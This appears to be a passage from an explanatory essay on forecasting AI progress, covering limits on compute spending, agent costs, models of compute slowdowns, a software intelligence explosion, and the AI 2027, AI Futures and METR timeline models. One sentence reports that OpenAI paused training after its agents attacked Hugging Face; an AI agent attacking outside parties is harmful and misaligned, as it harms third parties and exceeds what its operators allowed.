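In whole years, they would spend $1.28 trillion in 2027, or 4.1% of today's GDP, and $2.27 trillion in 2028, or 7.3%. The result depends on what one counts and assumes:

| Version of the example | Years until the limit |
|---|---|
| As above | 1.3 |
| GDP grows 5% a year | 1.5 |
| Spending grows 38% a year | 2.4 |
| The limit is 10% of GDP | 2.5 |
| Only AI infrastructure in the US counts | 3.2 |

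The 38% comes from Fitzgerald's expectation that the four firms will spend about a trillion dollars in 2027. The last row starts from 0.8% of GDP, which *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) gives for the first quarter of 2026. This figure is much lower than the firms' total because they also build abroad and buy things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Much of the equipment is also imported, which makes the effect on US growth hard to measure, according to Federal Reserve economists quoted in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

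Correcting other omissions would make the date earlier. The example leaves out every other company. *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026) found that adding just Oracle brought spending to about 2% of GDP in the first quarter, before most of the year's increase. The example also counts all spending equally, although a growing share will go towards replacing old chips.

The 5% limit is arbitrary. Epoch AI pointed out in 2024 that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so investing trillions would make sense if AI could do a substantial part of their work. How much companies can invest therefore depends on how much investors expect to earn, which could rise or fall quickly.

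A company's own cash is a tighter limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at the four firms and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their cash from operations was growing 23%. It projected that spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports that the five firms spent $556.9 billion and took in $542.9 billion over the first nine months of the year, the first time spending had exceeded cash in records going back to 2011. Epoch AI's projection was right, but it looked only a few months ahead.

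If both trends continued, spending would be 38% above operating cash a year after the crossing, and the firms would have to find more than a quarter of the money elsewhere. They have started to do so by cutting share buybacks by 83% and issuing $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The same article cites a Bank of America estimate that large cloud companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they take in. 王 (2026) reports in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* that S&P Global Ratings expects cash flow at six such companies to stay negative through 2027 and recover by 2029.

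Investors have reacted unevenly. Alphabet lost about 13% of its market value in a day after its October results, while Microsoft's shares rose. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, sees growing wariness about data centres. But Alphabet's advertising revenue had also disappointed, and a $5.2 billion European fine had contributed to its negative cash flow, so the fall doesn't reflect only investors' views of AI. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

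Longer construction times could slow the growth of compute even if money remains available. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that companies prefer to expand in steps, for example tenfold at a time, and see whether each one pays off before starting the next. Developers once rented the chips they needed, but now they have to wait for new data centres and factories. Compute grows tenfold a year if a tenfold step takes one year, but only 3.2-fold a year if it takes two.

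### What agents' longest tasks cost

Growing budgets also matter less if each new ability costs much more to use. METR's chart doesn't show what an agent spends on a task. Ord notes in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that over seven years, models grew 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Larger models cost more per token, so without any savings, the cost per task would have risen 400-million-fold. In that time, the length of tasks agents can complete grows only about 4,000-fold if it doubles every seven months.

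Cheaper chips and better algorithms have offset much of this, though exactly how much is uncertain. If tasks become three times as long each year and cost three times as much, an agent's hourly cost stays the same. If cost grows faster than length, agents will eventually cost more per hour than people. Ord thinks costs may be rising at least as fast as task length. In that case, part of METR's trend would come from spending more on each task, and companies might not want to use agents for the longest tasks.

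Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reached the opposite conclusion. It divided the cost of running an agent on a task by the cost of having a person do it, and found that for tasks at the limit of each model's ability, this ratio has not risen from one frontier model to the next. Among the tasks that models completed, the ratio was also no higher for longer ones. Even when Redwood Research capped an agent's spending at 1/32 of the human cost, for example $10 on a $320 job, the time horizon doubled about every three months.

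The last result weakens Ord's argument the most, because a trend that depended on rising spending should have slowed sharply when spending was capped. But the result covers only the kind of task METR uses, and few of METR's tasks are very long. Ord's point also still applies to record results that developers get by letting a model reason at enormous length.

Such results quickly become cheaper. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of these rates, an agent that costs ten times as much as a person would cost about the same as the person a year later. High costs at the frontier would then delay widespread use by only about a year.

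Companies are also getting more out of their chips. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Better use of the hardware accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. Demand for tokens has still been growing much faster than supply.

Whether revenue can keep pace is less clear. A commenter in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* cites OpenAI's argument that better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the next round of compute. 王 reports that in the third quarter of 2026, cloud revenue grew 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google. Capital spending at the four largest firms rose 84% over the same period, faster than cloud revenue at Amazon and Azure but slower than at Google.

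Ord wrote in the same thread that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The Epoch Capabilities Index showed no slowdown up to September 2026, but his forecast is about later years. The share calculation for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI suggests a slowdown in compute at around the same time, and it doesn't depend on what agents cost.

### From slower compute to later abilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay capabilities. They assume that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, the product of training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A. Efficiency in turn improves through experiments, which use compute E:

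Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The constant λ describes how much additional experiments help, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find. After a while, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a developer's compute, and F is a power law, then

growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

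where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore doubles the doubling time of the horizon. If compute stops growing, the exponential growth of the horizon stops too, because efficiency no longer grows exponentially without more experiments. This is much more pessimistic than assuming that efficiency would keep tripling every year. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that many algorithmic gains depend on scale supports the pessimistic version to some extent.

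Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, reported in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the doublings they require fall in the slow period. If the horizon doubles every seven months for two years and every 14 months after that, a milestone five doublings away arrives 11 months later than it would have without the slowdown, and one ten doublings away arrives almost four years later.

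To test their power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line, with a similar slope for both families. They estimate that ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 when algorithms stay the same. But the line bent slightly downwards at the top. Allowing for that bend lengthened the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven, so the dates depend heavily on a bend for which two model families provide little evidence.

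The result depends less on the basic model's assumption that compute is the only input to research. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%. They leave out the possibility that AI will speed up its own research enough to escape the shortage of compute.

The model's largest problem is that it depends on steady growth in both the horizon and compute, but the horizon has grown faster since 2024. METR's estimate of its doubling time fell from about seven months to about four or less, while Epoch AI still estimates that training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Something other than the growth rate of compute must have accelerated the trend, and reasoning models are the obvious candidate. The 2029 and 2033 dates are also based on the old seven-month trend, so both may be too late.

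The proportional rule is still useful for estimating the size of a slowdown. If a developer's compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, the growth rate would fall by about a third, and a four-month doubling time would lengthen to six months.

### Slowing down by choice

A trend can also slow because a company decides to pause or delay training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

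A two-week pause has little effect on a long forecast. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the pause leaves it about 8% lower than it would have been. Suppliers also keep delivering chips during a pause, so a developer may be able to catch up afterwards. A pause long enough to make companies cancel data centres would have a larger effect, because they would have to wait for construction again when they restarted. Fitzgerald forecasts a trillion dollars in 2027, provided there is no serious "pacing" of the AI market.

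## Models that combine causes with trends

Other forecasters include the feedback that Whitfill and colleagues left out, in which AI speeds up its own development. In their models, researchers and compute produce better algorithms, and better algorithms and more compute make AI more capable. More capable AI then does part of the research. Forecasters can alter one link, for example by slowing the growth of compute, and see how the predicted dates change. But they have to estimate the strength of every link, and nobody has measured most of them well.

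### Automated research on fixed hardware

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) studies a simple case in which AI does all AI research and the amount of hardware stays fixed. In its example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers make AI software twice as efficient, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. Good ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more papers, and how many more determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

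| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, if the number triples | Months | Papers needed, if the number rises by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 5th | 16 | 162 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.6 |

If the number of papers needed for each doubling also doubles, every doubling takes two months, because the number of researchers doubles too. If the number of papers triples each time, progress slows, and five doublings take 26 months. If it rises by half, five doublings take six months, and infinitely many would mathematically fit into eight, though physical limits would end the process before then.

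Eth and Davidson describe this with a single quantity, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each software doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers do it. The length of each doubling relative to the previous one is therefore

2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings, or about 1,000-fold growth, take this long:

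| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to 1,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 2 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 5 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 months |

These figures assume that ten researchers achieve in one month what one researcher achieves in ten months. Relaxing that assumption would bring all the rows closer to the r = 1 case. Progress that slows over time could still be fast at first. With r at 0.7, software would improve 32-fold in the first ten months.

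The main evidence about r comes from an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition, which compared gains in efficiency with the number of researchers in the field. It gives a median of 1.4 and a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson think that refinements made after the main training run and entirely new abilities could each double r, so they guess 1 to 4. They then lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more hardware every year and automated researchers in this case would not. They put the chance of accelerating progress at 30% to 60%. The forecast depends heavily on r, since their final range corresponds to anything from 85 years to three months in the table above.

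They respond to the hardware problem by arguing that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI's did for GPT-4. But they call it an open question whether past inventions such as the transformer depended on growing hardware. Gundlach and colleagues have since found that the transformer's advantage depends heavily on scale, which is a reason to favour the lower part of the range.

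Training time is another obstacle, since developers usually have to train a new model before it can help with research. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 75% as long as the last, all of them together take

2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months

At 90%, the total is 20 months. Shorter runs also use up efficiency gains that could have gone into a better model. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

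### The AI 2027 model and titotal's critique

In practice, AI takes over research gradually while companies keep adding hardware. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, tried to model both processes for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, AI automates all coding and then reaches superintelligence, both during 2027.

The simpler of the group's two models extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon until it reached the length the forecaster judged sufficient for a "superhuman coder". It then moved the date earlier to account for AI's help with research. In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique, and AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* addresses the main points.

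Titotal objected that the group had little justification for putting so much weight on a curve where each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. The group concedes that its reasoning was underdeveloped, but says it should have given such curves more weight than the original 45%. It mainly argues that, because the horizon is defined in human working time, an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which an exponential never reaches. It adds that the skills needed for very long tasks overlap more than those for short ones, so later doublings should come more easily.

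The first argument is sound if AI does eventually surpass people at tasks of every length, but it doesn't establish when the curve bends. A bend that comes after AI has automated coding can't make that automation happen sooner.

Another complaint was that the forecast date hardly depended on the starting horizon. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time. Infinitely many doublings would then take 6 / 0.1 = 60 months in total, whatever the starting point. Reaching a working month of 167 hours takes 38 months from a 15-minute horizon and 52 months from a one-second horizon. A 900-fold difference in measured ability therefore changes the date by only 14 months, compared with almost five years if the doubling time stayed at six months.

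A defender could reply that anyone who started from one-second tasks would choose a different curve. Kokotajlo makes a related point about the group's later model, saying that with a different curve he would also interpret long horizons differently. This is reasonable, but it means the date depends more on the forecaster's judgment about the curve than on the measured horizon.

Titotal also wanted a model to have either a strong theoretical basis or a record of fitting past data. With so many adjustable numbers, curves that predict very different futures can fit the same few horizons. The group agrees about the curves, but answers that people have to guess about AI when they make long-term plans, such as whether to go to law school, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". The group doesn't show that models of this kind have beaten intuition, and Kokotajlo cites an earlier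 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, as an intuitive forecast that worked well.

The critique found a coding mistake that had shifted the forecast by nine months. Correcting it, along with other problems that titotal and another reviewer raised, moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Writing a model down lets outsiders check it for mistakes like this, which they can't do with someone's intuition.

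### The AI Futures Model step by step

The group replaced this model in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) works as follows:

1. The forecaster extends METR's 80% time horizon and decides how long it must be for an "Automated Coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. This sets the effective compute that full coding automation requires.
2. Projections of the leading company's compute and staff determine how fast effective compute grows. Both slow down in later years.
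3. As AI takes over coding, the company runs experiments sooner. This helps less and less as compute for experiments runs short.
4. AI also improves at "research taste", which means choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. When its taste matches that of the best human researcher, the company has a "Superhuman AI Researcher" and no longer needs people for AI research.
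5. From then on, progress depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

Step 5 resembles the condition that r exceeds 1. In 38% of simulations with varied values for the uncertain parameters, better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, but the full model also includes growing compute, which helps sustain progress.

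With every parameter at its median, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. About two years of this five-year difference came from assuming that AI helps less with research before it can do all the coding. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for compute to run experiments, and revised parameter values each added about a year. The group says these changes to the model shifted its views more than new evidence did.

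It also says that data support only some of the parameters and the rest are intuitive guesses. The most important guess is again whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Kokotajlo found that assuming a constant doubling time would delay his date for an Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) says that changing this one parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

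The forecasters then adjust the results by hand. In December, Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages.

### How the dates moved in 2026

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
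| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | around the end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) explains the April change. After METR published new tasks and results for new models, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

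A simple calculation shows how much each revision matters. An 80% horizon of one hour must double about 12.6 times to reach three working years and 11 times to reach one. At 5.5 months per doubling, reaching three years takes 69 months. Shortening the doubling time to four months cuts this to 50 months, and also lowering the requirement to one year cuts it to 44. Measurements mostly support the shorter doubling time, but the lower requirement is a judgment about what one year's work would mean. The full model gives different dates because it includes feedback and changing growth rates.

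By August, the group had become less satisfied with the time horizon as its anchor. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that it has "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added revenue and coding uplift as anchors, and each author chose how to weight the three.

Uplift measures how many times faster programmers work with AI. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. Suppose that uplift is 1.5 today, that the excess over 1 doubles every six months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 9. The number of doublings required is

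log₂((9 − 1) / (1.5 − 1)) = 4

and the date is two years away. The final 9 is still a guess, but it concerns the speed of research directly, while a time horizon must first be converted into speed.

METR's report on Anthropic had a larger effect than any of these refinements. METR's overall estimate was a twofold acceleration, with anything from 1.3-fold to threefold also plausible. At the 80% share that METR attributes to AI, AI's contribution on a logarithmic scale is

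2^0.8 ≈ 1.7-fold

with a range from 1.2 to 2.4 if the 80% is right. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance a little below 50%.

### A model with eight parameters

The METR note that criticised the reliance on time horizons offers a smaller model, with eight parameters instead of 33. Let S be algorithmic efficiency, C compute, L the number of human researchers and f the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency then grows according to

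dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

As in Whitfill and colleagues' model, β describes how much harder new ideas become to find. The new constants α and ζ describe how much labour and compute contribute. People work only on tasks that AI can't do, so when AI can do half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and at 99% it gets 100 times as many. Because research also needs compute, 100 times as much labour per task multiplies research output only 2.5-fold if α is 0.2.

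The share of tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped function, σ, of effective compute:

f = σ(v × ln(C × S / E))

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads after that. METR assumes that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032, although in this model AI never automates research completely and the horizon never grows faster than exponentially.

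Using fewer parameters makes a model's main guesses easier to see but doesn't remove them. Under METR's range for the parameter v, moving from 50% to 99% automation requires effective compute to grow between 1,000-fold and 240-million-fold. In the model, efficiency initially grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, going from 50% to 99% automation would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years without feedback.

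METR concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. It says its results roughly match those of the larger model, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because METR took its parameter ranges partly from other forecasting models and partly from asking people informally. METR also says that testing its model on data from before 2026 probably isn't feasible, since AI did very little of the research before 2025.

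### Comparing the forecasts with events

*AI 2027* made many specific predictions for 2025, so it can be at least partly tested. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared its numerical predictions with events and concluded in February that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote it, raised this estimate to about 75% in July, after more data came in. In August, the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%.

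The result depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo average the predictions. Combining categories of predictions gives 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The scenario covers the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 58% of its pace, those events would take 57 months and end in January 2030, and at 84% they would end in July 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower percentages.

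They were also grading their own work. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential forecasting models, examine how sensitive the models are to their assumptions, and compare predictions with outcomes. Even an independent grade would provide little evidence about feedback, because extending a simple trend line could have produced many of the same predictions for 2025.

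METR's report comes closer to testing the feedback itself. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the acceleration it attributes to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, they had judged overall progress to be behind the scenario. Both findings could be right if AI began to speed up research at a lower level of ability than the scenario assumed. METR may also have overestimated the acceleration.

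Zvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold and made a single jump less plausible. But Anthropic redacted parts of the report, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge how long the acceleration can last.

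A faster pace isn't enough to estimate r, either. Anthropic's compute was growing during the same period, and r above 1 requires progress to keep accelerating when hardware stays fixed. Researchers would need to measure the speed-up repeatedly and separate the effect of better software from that of more compute.

The acceleration also surprised most of the people who had modelled it. According to Zvi, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for the year. Lifland and colleagues call the result "very unexpected". Their model centred on feedback, but they hadn't expected as much of it as METR reported three months after their August update. With the model, they could quickly work out what the new figure implied for later milestones, which they couldn't have done with a fitted line. The dates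 still depend on parameters they chose by judgment.
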